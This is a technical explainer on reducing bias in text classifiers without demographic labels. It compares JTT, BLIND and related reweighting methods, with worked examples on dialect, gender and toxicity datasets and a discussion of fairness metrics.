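# Debiasing text classifiers without demographic labels by using the model's own mistakes

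## How bias in a text classifier arises and is measured

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Organisations use classifiers to find abusive comments, to tell favourable messages from hostile ones, and to sort online profiles by occupation. Many classifiers work better for some people than for others. For example, a classifier may misclassify the profiles of female surgeons more often than those of male surgeons, or misclassify the mood of a tweet more often when its author writes in African-American English. Most methods for reducing this kind of bias need demographic labels, which record the gender, race or dialect associated with each example. Developers often lack these labels because of privacy law and cost.

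Some training methods use the classifier's own successes and failures in place of demographic labels. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) gives more weight to training examples that a first model gets wrong. *BLIND* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) gives less weight to examples on which a small auxiliary classifier can predict whether the main model succeeds. Most of those are examples the main model gets right. Both methods aim to make the classifier fairer, usually with some loss of overall accuracy. How worthwhile this trade-off looks depends on how the bias got into the classifier and which measure of fairness one picks.

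### The classifier and standard training

Most classifiers in this research consist of an encoder and a linear output layer. The encoder, usually a language model such as Google's BERT that has already been trained on large amounts of general text, converts the input into a representation vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The output layer then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of these numbers. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Developers fine-tune the whole model, adjusting the encoder and output layer together on examples with known answers.

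A loss function guides the adjustment. The usual choice for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. A probability of 0.9 for the right class costs about 0.1, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are the most expensive. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model settings θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

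minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ its correct label and ℓ the loss. Every example has weight 1/n, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has 1% of the total weight. Misclassifying half of that group lowers overall accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### How dialect becomes a shortcut

A shortcut feature is an easily learned feature that correlates with the correct label in the training data but is not a sound reason for choosing that label. Dialect in tweets is a good example because researchers can control how strongly it correlates with the label.

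The tweets come from Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. They collected 59.2 million tweets with location data and looked up the racial make-up of the small census area where each author had posted. They then fitted a statistical model that relates those percentages to the words people use and estimates how far a tweet or a user leans towards African-American English. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, kept tweets whose dialect label had a confidence above 80%. They labelled each tweet positive or negative according to its emojis, then deleted the emojis so that the classifier had to work from the words.

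Both kinds of label are rough. Blodgett and colleagues point out that not all African Americans speak the dialect and that not all its speakers are African American. Elazar and Goldberg went through their classifier's errors by hand and found many tweets whose mood was ambiguous.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) built several versions of this dataset in *Null It Out*. Each has equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers in each dialect, and only the mix of dialects within each mood changes. In the 70% version, 70% of the happy tweets are in African-American English and 30% in Standard American English, while the sad tweets have the opposite proportions. A program that used only dialect, answering "happy" to every tweet in African-American English and "sad" to the rest, would be right 70% of the time.

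The model learns this regularity during training. Each happy tweet in African-American English pushes it to link everything in the tweet with happiness, including spellings and grammar typical of the dialect. Sad tweets in the dialect push it the other way, but there are fewer of them, so the model ends up treating the dialect itself as evidence of happiness. This does little harm when the words make the mood plain, but it can decide the prediction when a tweet is unclear. The errors therefore collect among sad tweets in African-American English and happy tweets in Standard American English.

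Ravfogel and colleagues found that as the share of African-American English in the happy class rose from 50% to 80%, the classifier's accuracy rose from 0.76 to 0.84, and the difference between the dialects in how often it recognised a tweet's true class rose from 0.19 to 0.45. Standard training does not discourage the shortcut of predicting sentiment from dialect, because the shortcut makes the model more accurate even as it makes it less fair. The accuracy gain holds only if new tweets have the same skew.

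A difference of 0.19 remained even with perfectly balanced classes, so correlation in the training data does not explain all of it. Part of the remainder may come from tools that handle the dialect poorly. Blodgett and colleagues found that existing software for language identification and grammatical parsing did worse on African-American English than on the language of white-aligned users.

Dialect also affects the model's internal representations. Elazar and Goldberg trained a sentiment classifier, froze it, and then trained a second network to predict the author's racial category from the representation vector alone. The second network was right 64.5% of the time when the sentiment data were balanced and 73.5% when they were skewed, compared with 50% for chance. An auxiliary classifier that takes the same kind of vector as input, as BLIND's does, can therefore use demographic information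 even though no one has supplied any.

### Biographies, comments and sentence pairs

Three other datasets recur in the evidence. The first, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), contains 397,340 English biographies collected from the web. They cover 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The first sentence of each biography states the occupation, so the researchers removed it, and the classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest. The gender labels come from the pronouns in the text, so they are binary.

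Those pronouns are also an obvious shortcut, because few of the occupations have equal numbers of women and men. To test how much classifiers rely on them, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she", and left everything else unchanged. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the type of classifier. Of the female rappers whom the simplest classifier recognised as rappers only after the swap, 14.7% had previously been classified as models.

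*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced CivilComments, a dataset of nearly two million online comments. Human raters judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. For 450,000 of the comments, raters also recorded which identities the text refers to. People often attack certain groups online, so the names of those groups appear in many toxic comments, and a classifier can learn to treat the names themselves as signs of toxicity. It may then label a harmless remark that mentions Muslims as toxic.

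The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) includes a version of this dataset with eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Combining each identity with each of the two labels gives 16 groups, which overlap because one comment can mention both women and Muslims. These are the identities of the people mentioned in a comment, whereas the tweets use the author's identity and the biographies use the subject's.

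Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nobody" for contradictions, so a classifier can use negation as a shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, split the data into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contains a negation word. Only 1,521 of their 206,175 training pairs have a second sentence that contains a negation word and follows from the first. MultiNLI has no demographic content, so results on it are evidence about how a method handles shortcuts, and only indirectly about fairness to people.

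### Gaps between groups

One way to score fairness is to compare two groups and look at the difference. The most common version uses the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real members of a class that the classifier recognises. For a gender g and an occupation y,

TPR(g, y) = P(prediction = y | gender = g, true occupation = y)

and the TPR gap is the rate for one gender minus the rate for the other. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, give the example of a system that filters CVs. A gap in favour of men means that, among people who are qualified, the system passes over women more often.

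De-Arteaga and colleagues found such a gap for surgeons. Their simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so out of 1,000 surgeons, the classifier would find about 606 of the 854 men and about 80 of the 146 women. A recruiter who relied on its output would see a pool of surgeons that is 11.6% female, a greater imbalance than in the test data.

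With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, which researchers can combine into one figure in several ways. They can add up the absolute values, or they can take the root mean square by squaring each gap, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. For example, gaps of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20 have an average of 0.08 but a root mean square of about 0.12.

Another summary is the correlation, across occupations, between the TPR gap and the share of women in the occupation. For the classifier in the surgeon example it was 0.85, so women tended to do better relative to men in occupations with a larger share of women. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so halving every gap would leave it unchanged.

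Three further metrics compare whole probability distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

- Independence compares the model's predictions for one demographic group with its predictions for everyone. It takes no account of the right answers, so even a perfect classifier scores badly when women and men really do hold different jobs in the test data.
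- Separation makes the same comparison within each true class, for instance among actual nurses only. It is a close relative of the TPR gap.
- Sufficiency starts from the prediction. Among the people the model labels as surgeons, it measures whether the chance of really being one depends on gender. The corresponding gap metric is the gap in precision, the share of such predictions that are correct.

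These metrics do not rise and fall together, and the make-up of the test set can change them drastically. Orgad and Belinkov tested one occupation classifier on the original biographies and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, one made by dropping biographies and the other by repeating some. The correlation between TPR gaps and the share of women barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 on both balanced versions, as expected, because TPR is already calculated separately for each gender within each occupation. The correlation between precision gaps and the share of women went from 0.71 to −0.89 on the version with dropped biographies and to −0.80 on the other, so the apparent direction of the bias reversed. Sufficiency fell from 1.94 to 0.74 on one balanced version and rose to 9.15 on the other.

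Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets and used them to evaluate BLIND. This is reasonable, but their figures for sufficiency or precision cannot be compared directly with figures from an unbalanced test set. The cut-off also matters when a classifier produces a score, as toxicity classifiers often do. Borkan and colleagues warn that changing the score at which a comment counts as toxic can change the measured bias a great deal.

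### Worst-group accuracy

The other way to score fairness is to report the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The groups usually combine an attribute with a class, such as non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. On CivilComments, *WILDS* reports the lowest accuracy across 16 groups, which are the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of the eight identities.

A classifier can have high average accuracy and still do poorly on some groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI in the standard way until it classified at least 99.9% of the training sentence pairs correctly in every group. On new pairs, its accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% on the group where it did worst.

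When each group is one gender within one class, accuracy on that group is the TPR from the previous calculation. Worst-group accuracy and the TPR gap then use the same rates, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. The table starts with the surgeon figures and adds three invented outcomes of a debiasing method, keeping the share of women at 14.6%.

| Outcome | Men recognised | Women recognised | TPR gap (points) | Worst-group accuracy | All surgeons recognised |
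|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 71% | 54.5% | 16.5 | 54.5% | 68.6% |
| Women catch up | 71% | 71% | 0 | 71% | 71% |
| Men fall back | 54.5% | 54.5% | 0 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Both improve, men more | 80% | 60% | 20 | 60% | 77.1% |

"Women catch up" and "men fall back" result in the same gap, but in "men fall back" no woman is better off than before and the classifier misses many more surgeons. In the last row, women gain but the gap still widens. A smaller gap is therefore hard to interpret without the rates behind it, or at least the overall accuracy.

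Worst-group accuracy depends on a single group, so a few test examples can shift it if that group is small. It can also be low because a class is hard for every group. If a classifier recognised 40% of both the women and the men in some occupation, worst-group accuracy would be at most 40%, even though that occupation had no gender gap.

The two approaches reflect different ideas of fairness. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts group fairness, which reduces disparities between groups, with Rawlsian fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which improves outcomes for the worst-off group. The distinction is less clear in practice, because the survey's formula for Rawlsian fairness minimises the variance of average benefit across groups, and a model that served every group equally badly would satisfy it. Research on JTT mostly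 reports worst-group accuracy, while Orgad and Belinkov report gaps and the three distribution metrics for BLIND, so the results are awkward to compare.

### Methods that use demographic labels

Four methods that rely on demographic information serve as the usual points of comparison.

- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), in the version of Sagawa and colleagues, replaces the average loss of standard training with the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. It needs to know the group of every training example.
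- INLP (iterative nullspace projection), from Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a linear classifier to predict gender or race from the representation vectors, removes the directions that this classifier uses, and repeats the two steps until no linear classifier can do better than guessing the majority group.
- RLACE, the method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), pursues the same goal through a contest between a linear predictor of the attribute and a projection that removes a fixed number of directions. Like INLP, it offers no protection against non-linear classifiers.
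- Scrubbing deletes first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the text before training.

Scrubbing doesn't require a label on each example, but someone must decide in advance that gender is the problem and list the words to remove. It also leaves information about gender in the text. De-Arteaga and colleagues scrubbed a set of biographies with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation and could still predict gender with up to 68.2% accuracy. With the pronouns gone, words such as "husband", "mother" and "women" still gave some indication of gender.

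## How JTT and BLIND turn a model's mistakes into training weights

JTT and BLIND keep the loss function of standard training but replace the equal weight 1/n with a weight wᵢ that differs from example to example:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The weights depend on whether a model's predictions match the task labels, which developers can always check on their own training data. The ratios between weights matter most, because doubling every weight leaves the best θ unchanged. A method can therefore emphasize some examples either by raising their weights or by lowering all the others. JTT raises the weights of mistakes, while BLIND lowers weights, mainly those of correctly classified examples, so mistakes usually gain relative weight too.

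### Learning from Failure

The closest forerunner of JTT comes from image recognition. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained two networks side by side. They deliberately made one biased and gave the examples it got wrong more weight in training the other.

Nam and colleagues first tested when a correlation in the training data harms a model. In their Colored MNIST dataset, each handwritten digit has a paired colour, and 99% of the training images show the digit in that colour. A network trained to recognise digits from these images was right only 50.3% of the time on test images that combined digits and colours evenly, compared with 96.4% for the same kind of network trained on data without the correlation. But when the task was to recognise colours, with the digits as the possible shortcut, the correlation barely reduced accuracy (99.97%, compared with 100% without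 it). The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain the difference. They concluded that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the task.

They also tracked the loss during training. It fell quickly to almost zero on images that fit the shortcut. On images that contradict the shortcut, it rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on the other images was low. A high loss early in training is therefore a sign that an example contradicts the shortcut. The loss becomes less informative later, as the network learns to fit these examples too.

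*Learning from Failure* exaggerates this early phase. The biased network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy:

GCE(p) = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the right class, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient of GCE, which determines how far each example moves the network's weights, is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, as Nam and colleagues used, this factor is 0.93 for an example at p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one at p = 0.1. Examples that the network already gets right therefore gain influence relative to those it gets wrong, which further entrenches the shortcut.

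Zhang and Sabuncu proposed this loss in 2018 for data with wrong labels, where it makes sense to give less weight to examples that the model fits poorly. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) explains that the loss leads a classifier to ignore examples for which its current decision rule fails. This is useful for training a deliberately biased network, though it would be a drawback in a classifier meant for use.

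The debiased network uses ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by its relative difficulty:

W = CE(biased) / (CE(biased) + CE(debiased))

CE is the example's cross-entropy loss under each network. For an image that fits the shortcut, the biased network might give the right class a probability of 0.9 and the debiased network 0.6. The losses are then about 0.11 and 0.51, so W is 0.17. For an image that contradicts the shortcut, the probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.4, giving losses of 2.30 and 0.92 and a W of 0.72.

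Both networks update on every batch of examples, so the weights keep changing. Because the loss on a single example fluctuates, Nam and colleagues computed W from a running average of past losses. *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* argues that stabilising measures distort the weights and proposes a weighting that doesn't use them.

The deliberate biasing was essential. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased network with GCE, the debiased network reached 74.0% on Colored MNIST. With ordinary cross-entropy, it reached only 49.9%, about the same as with no debiasing. A network trained in the ordinary way for the full period also learns part of the real task, so its losses separate the two kinds of image less well.

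### JTT

JTT, by Liu and colleagues, relies on stopping the first model early and computes the weights only once. It drops the special loss and the simultaneous training. It has four steps.

1. Train a first model in the standard way for T epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. Run this model on the same training data and collect every example that it misclassifies. These examples form the error set E.
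3. Build a new training set that contains λ copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second model in the standard way on the new set, and use only this model for predictions.

Apart from constant factors, the second model minimises

λ · Σ ℓ(x, y; θ) over examples in E + Σ ℓ(x, y; θ) over all other examples

With λ = 1, this is standard training. JTT gives each example one of two weights, whereas *Learning from Failure* uses graded weights. An example that the first model narrowly misclassified gets the same λ copies as one it misclassified by a wide margin, and an example it narrowly got right gets one copy.

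Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, the first model misclassifies 100, and λ is 6. The new set contains six copies of each misclassified example and one copy of each of the other 900, for a total of 1,500. Misclassified examples now make up 40% of the training data, up from 10%. In general, if they make up a share e of the original data, their new share is λe / (1 + (λ − 1)e).

JTT can help a disadvantaged group only if that group is over-represented among the errors. Say 50 of the 1,000 examples belong to such a group, and the first model gets 40 of them wrong, along with 60 of the other 950. After copying, the group has 40 × 6 + 10 = 250 entries out of 1,500, which raises its share from 5% to 17%. If the first model had misclassified only 5 of the 50, in line with its overall error rate, the group would have 5 × 6 + 45 = 75 entries, which is still 5%.

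Copying examples also increases the second model's training steps per epoch, in this case by 50%. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that repeating examples may work partly like training for longer, an effect that would not depend on which examples are copied.

### Why the first model has to stop early

A large network will eventually fit nearly all its training data. For example, the BERT model that Sagawa and colleagues trained on MultiNLI would leave an error set of at most about 200 sentence pairs. If the error set is empty, the second round of training repeats the first.

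Stopping too early is no better, because a model that has barely started to learn makes mistakes in every group. If it misclassifies half of every group, JTT copies half of every group, and the proportions stay the same. The mistakes are useful in between, after the model has learned the shortcut but before it has fitted the exceptions.

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, showed that such a period exists when BERT learns from text. They added a number to the second sentence in 30% of MultiNLI's training pairs. Each number stood for one of the three labels and matched the true label in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the version of the data. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly all test pairs with a matching number and wrong on nearly all test pairs with a misleading one. An error set collected then would have contained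 nearly all the misleading pairs and few others. But a number at the end of a sentence is a much cleaner signal than dialect or gender, so error sets from real data are likely to be more mixed.

The best T depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, Liu and colleagues varied T from 20 to 100 epochs and found that accuracy on the worst group was high between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. They used T = 60 and λ = 100. On the two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, they used T = 2 and λ = 6, choosing these values with a group-labelled validation set. The first model therefore stopped after two full passes through the text data, while the second trained for up to five. Two passes is still much longer than the short initial phase in which Utama and colleagues saw the most extreme reliance on the shortcut. On text, JTT also worked best when the two models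 used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into updates. These were plain stochastic gradient descent for the first model and AdamW, the usual choice for BERT, for the second.

### From focal loss to weak learners

BLIND descends from a method for finding objects in photographs. A program of this kind checks around 100,000 places in each image, and nearly all of them contain only background. Each easy patch of background adds little to the loss, but together they drown out the few patches that contain an object. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, multiplied the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

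FL(p) = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, which worked best in the experiments, an example at p = 0.9 has one hundredth of its usual loss, and an example at p = 0.5 or below has at least a quarter.

Focal loss favours hard examples, unlike generalised cross-entropy, whose factor p^q favours easy ones. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of outliers. Mislabelled examples are often outliers, so focal loss can give them extra weight. JTT and BLIND carry the same risk because they cannot tell whether a mistake comes from a shortcut or a wrong label.

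In focal loss, the model's own confidence sets the weight. Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, took the confidence from a separate model that had access only to the suspected shortcut. For sentence pairs, this bias-only model received only the second sentence, so it could not judge whether one follows from the other, and its correct answers had to come from clues such as negation words. Their debiased focal loss gives each example the weight (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the right label. The two models train together, but the bias-only model's loss does not change any encoder they share, because that would train the encoder to supply the features the method is meant to discourage. Developers discard the bias-only model after training.

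Mahabadi and colleagues also tried a product of experts. This method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class, rescales the results to sum to one, and trains the main model on the loss of the combined prediction. With two classes, if the bias-only model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the main model gives it 0.6, the combined probability is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or 0.93. The loss is then small, so the main model learns little from that example.

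Both techniques require someone to know the shortcut beforehand. Weak-learner methods avoid this requirement by using a model too limited to learn much besides shortcuts. Utama and colleagues trained a copy of the main model on a small random subset of the data, for enough epochs to make its predictions confident. They then ran it on the remaining training examples and gave each the weight 1 − p, where p is again the probability the model assigned to the right label. The weak model had not trained on these examples, so it could not have memorised their labels. JTT instead evaluates its first model on the same examples used to train it.

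Using the weak model worked about as well as having researchers specify the shortcut by hand. HANS is a test set of sentence pairs that use the same words but may differ in meaning, such as "cat caught a mouse" and "mouse caught a cat". BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.6% with the weak model's weights, compared with 69.2% with the hand-specified shortcut.

However, down-weighting many examples wastes training data, and a weak learner that picks up several shortcuts causes more examples to be down-weighted. Utama and colleagues therefore added an option that gradually evens out the weights during training. They acknowledge that this may let the model pick up the shortcuts again.

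In *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (2020), Sanh, Wolf and colleagues instead limited the weak learner by giving it a smaller capacity, and combined it with the main model as a product of experts. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training* (2021), Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues built the bias model on the main model's own shallow representations, so they needed no separate network, and trained both models at the same time.

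### BLIND

BLIND also attaches an auxiliary classifier to the main model and trains the two together. Its auxiliary classifier predicts whether the main model will get the task label right, whereas in all the earlier methods it predicts the label itself, such as the sentiment of a tweet. BLIND does the following for each batch of training examples.

1. The encoder converts each text into a representation vector, and the output layer predicts a class.
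2. The training program compares the prediction with the task label and records a success or a failure.
3. The success detector, a single linear layer, takes the same vector and computes a probability of success and a probability of failure. It does not receive the task label.
4. The program looks up p, the probability that the detector gave to what actually happened, and sets the example's weight to (1 − p)^γ.
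5. The weighted loss updates the encoder and the output layer. The detector's own loss updates only the detector.

Written out, the loss for one example is

L = −(1 − p)^γ · log P(right class)

Orgad and Belinkov's equation lacks the minus sign. Taken literally, it would train the model to give the right class as little probability as possible. This must be a slip, since they state that γ = 0 restores ordinary cross-entropy. Mahabadi and colleagues' formula also lacks the sign, while *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), by Mendelson and Belinkov, includes it.

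Orgad and Belinkov reason that a detector with no knowledge of the task should struggle to predict the main model's success. If a linear layer can predict it, the main model is probably relying on a simple feature, and in a complex language task simple features are likely to be shortcuts. They apply the same reasoning to predictable failures.

The setting γ controls how strongly predictability counts:

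| Probability given to the actual outcome (p) | Weight at γ = 1 | Weight at γ = 2 | Weight at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

A second setting, the softmax temperature t, makes the detector's probabilities less extreme. It divides the detector's scores by t before the softmax turns them into probabilities. With two outcomes and t = 2, this takes the square root of the odds. A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, so it drops to 0.75, which has odds of 3 to 1. At γ = 2, this raises the weight about sixfold, from 0.01 to 0.0625.

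Orgad and Belinkov tried values of γ up to 16 and temperatures t up to 8. They found that a higher temperature often made training more stable, while very high values of γ caused training to collapse, leaving the model with very low accuracy. At γ = 16, even an example with p = 0.5 has a weight of only 1/65,536.

### How the weights counteract a shortcut

For example, in the 70% version of the skewed tweet data, 100 African-American English tweets whose mood is unclear from the words would include about 70 happy ones and 30 sad ones. A classifier that has learned the dialect shortcut labels them all as happy and is right on about 70. If their representation vectors are nearly the same, the detector cannot tell the happy tweets from the sad ones, so the best it can do is give each tweet a 0.7 probability of success.

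For the happy tweets, which the classifier gets right, p is 0.7. For the sad ones it is 0.3. With γ = 1, each happy tweet has a weight of 0.3 and each sad tweet a weight of 0.7, so each group totals 21 and dialect no longer pushes the classifier toward "happy". With γ = 2, the happy tweets total 6.3 and the sad ones 14.7, so dialect now pushes it toward "sad". The same arithmetic applies to any set of examples that the detector cannot tell apart, provided that its probability matches their true success rate. Successes and failures then have equal total weight at γ = 1, and the rarer outcome has more total weight at γ = 2.

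A detector can shift weight towards mistakes even if it has learned nothing about individual texts. If the main model is right on 90% of the training data, a detector that gives every example a 0.9 probability of success produces weights of 0.01 for successes and 0.81 for failures at γ = 2. BLIND then resembles JTT with a constantly changing error set and an up-weighting factor of 81. The better the detector distinguishes one text from another, the further BLIND goes beyond this.

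### Predictable failures

JTT weights all mistakes equally, whereas BLIND down-weights a mistake if the detector predicted it. Suppose the main model fails on 90 out of 100 similar examples, and the detector gives each a 0.9 probability of failure. At γ = 2, the 90 failures have a combined weight of 0.9, and the 10 successes have a combined weight of 8.1. Training therefore gives little weight to correcting the model's usual mistake. If those examples come from a disadvantaged group, BLIND could leave the group worse off than JTT would.

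Such cases should be rare with only two classes, because a classifier that is wrong on most of a set of similar examples can lower its loss by switching to the other class. With 28 occupations, the most common one in a set of similar biographies may account for only a third of them, so even the best guess is usually wrong. Orgad and Belinkov's results for BERT fit this pattern, since the detector gave the actual outcome a probability above 0.5 for 22% of the failures in sentiment classification and 33% of those in occupation classification. For successes the figures were 94% and 95%, so BLIND mostly down-weights examples that the model gets right.

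Orgad and Belinkov also tried a version that down-weights only predictable successes and leaves every failure at full weight. They report that it was less effective but give no figures, so although the result supports their view that predictable mistakes are also a sign of shallow features, it is hard to know how strong that support is.

The description of BLIND in a more recent software package changes the method in exactly this respect. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, define the weight as (1 − probability of success)^γ, whatever the actual outcome. At γ = 2 the two formulas compare as follows:

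| Detector's probability of success | Main model's prediction | Weight in the original BLIND | Weight in the *FairLangProc* formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | right | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Under the package's formula, predictable failures keep most of their weight, but unexpected failures, which are the mistakes that counteract a shortcut, lose nearly all of theirs. In the example of the 100 tweets, every tweet, happy or sad, would have a weight of 0.09, so the ratio would stay at 70 to 30. The package's sample code gives the detector two outputs, as in the original, so the program may not follow the printed formula. The sample detector also has two layers instead of one. Anyone who uses the package to reproduce BLIND should check which weight it computes.

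### DFL-demog

Orgad and Belinkov built a second version of their method, DFL-demog (debiased focal loss with demographics), for data that do have demographic labels. It uses the same linear detector and the same weight (1 − p)^γ, and the detector's loss still doesn't update the encoder, but the detector now predicts the person's gender or dialect. A biography gets less weight when its representation vector makes the subject's gender easy to predict.

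DFL-demog reduces a biography's weight regardless of whether the main model classified it correctly. A female surgeon's biography that the model misclassifies as a nurse's loses as much weight as a female nurse's biography that it classifies correctly, if gender is equally easy to read from both vectors. The model therefore learns less from all strongly gendered texts, including those that contradict the stereotype. In experiments, DFL-demog usually reduced bias more than BLIND did.

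Like adversarial training, DFL-demog attaches a demographic classifier to the encoder, but it uses the classifier only to adjust how much each example counts. The classifier's gradients never reach the encoder. Adversarial training reverses those gradients and passes them to the encoder, so that the encoder learns to hide the demographic attribute. Orgad and Belinkov tried adversarial training early on and found it too unstable to be practical.

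### Fixed and moving weights

The methods also differ in how long an example keeps its weight:

| Method | What the auxiliary model predicts | How weights shift | When weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Task label | Towards examples that are harder for the biased network than for the debiased one | Throughout training |
| JTT | Task label | Towards all errors of the first model | Never, once set |
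| Utama and colleagues | Task label | Away from examples that a weak model confidently gets right | Never, or gradually towards equality |
| BLIND | Success or failure of the main model | Away from predictable outcomes, mostly successes | Throughout training |
| DFL-demog | Gender or dialect | Away from examples that reveal the attribute | Throughout training |

JTT keeps λ copies of each example that the first model misclassified, even after the second model has learned to classify it correctly. In BLIND, when the main model begins to classify a previously misclassified example correctly, the example's weight drops immediately if the detector predicted success.

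Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters for JTT on Waterbirds, a dataset of images made by cutting birds out of one photograph and pasting them onto another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, so a model can use the background as a shortcut. The researchers trained the first model as usual, then replaced the error set at regular intervals with the second model's current mistakes. They chose new settings for each interval.

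| Error set | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (normal JTT) | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Refreshed every 50 epochs | 93.1% | 88.6% |
| Refreshed every 30 epochs | 91.4% | 86.8% |
| Refreshed every 20 epochs | 86.3% | 72.1% |
| Refreshed every 10 epochs | 89.2% | 77.1% |

Refreshing every 10 or 20 epochs lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points and also lowered average accuracy. At 20 epochs, worst-group accuracy was no better than the 72.6% from standard training. Refreshing every 30 or 50 epochs did no harm. The problem therefore seems to be refreshing too often, not using newer mistakes.

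A fixed error set probably has an advantage because weights that are recomputed during training swing back and forth. Liu and colleagues saw this in CVaR DRO, which keeps recomputing which examples have the highest loss and trains only on those. At some points in its training on Waterbirds, the selected examples included as few as 20% of the images from the worst group, while JTT's fixed error set contained nearly 90% of them. Still, the researchers list the advantage of a fixed set among the things theory has yet to explain.

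The result does not carry over directly to BLIND, even though BLIND changes its weights with every batch. Its weights are graded, and the detector gives similar probabilities to similar texts, so correcting a single mistake need not cause a sudden jump for a whole group. Training is also much longer on Waterbirds, a small dataset on which models train for up to 300 epochs, than it was on text, where Liu and colleagues trained for at most five epochs and Orgad and Belinkov for ten. Freezing BLIND's weights partway through training and comparing the outcome would test this directly, but Orgad and Belinkov don't report doing so.

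## Theory: when mistakes can reveal group membership

JTT and BLIND get information about groups only from which predictions are right and which are wrong. This information is useful only under three assumptions. First, the model learns the shortcut before the reliable features, so for a while its mistakes are mainly on examples that contradict the shortcut. Second, the groups differ in error rate. Third, the task labels are correct, since a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a mistake.

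### The minority's share of the mistakes

Suppose a minority group makes up 100 of 1,000 training examples. The first model misclassifies 40% of this group and 5% of the rest, which comes to 40 and 45 mistakes. The minority then accounts for 40 of the 85 mistakes, or 47%, although it is only 10% of the data. In general, if a group has a share m of the data and an error rate a, and everyone else has an error rate b, the group's share of the mistakes is

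m·a / (m·a + (1 − m)·b)

For a given group size, the minority's share of the mistakes depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. Error rates of 8% and 1% would also give 47%, but with far fewer mistakes to work with. If the error rates are equal, the minority makes up 10% of the mistakes, the same as its share of the data, so the mistakes give no information about group membership.

Even in the favourable case, the error set is a rough substitute for group labels. More than half of its examples come from the majority, and it leaves out 60 of the 100 minority examples. With λ = 6, JTT would raise the minority's share of the training data from 10% to 21%. Using group labels to make six copies of every minority example would raise it to 40%.

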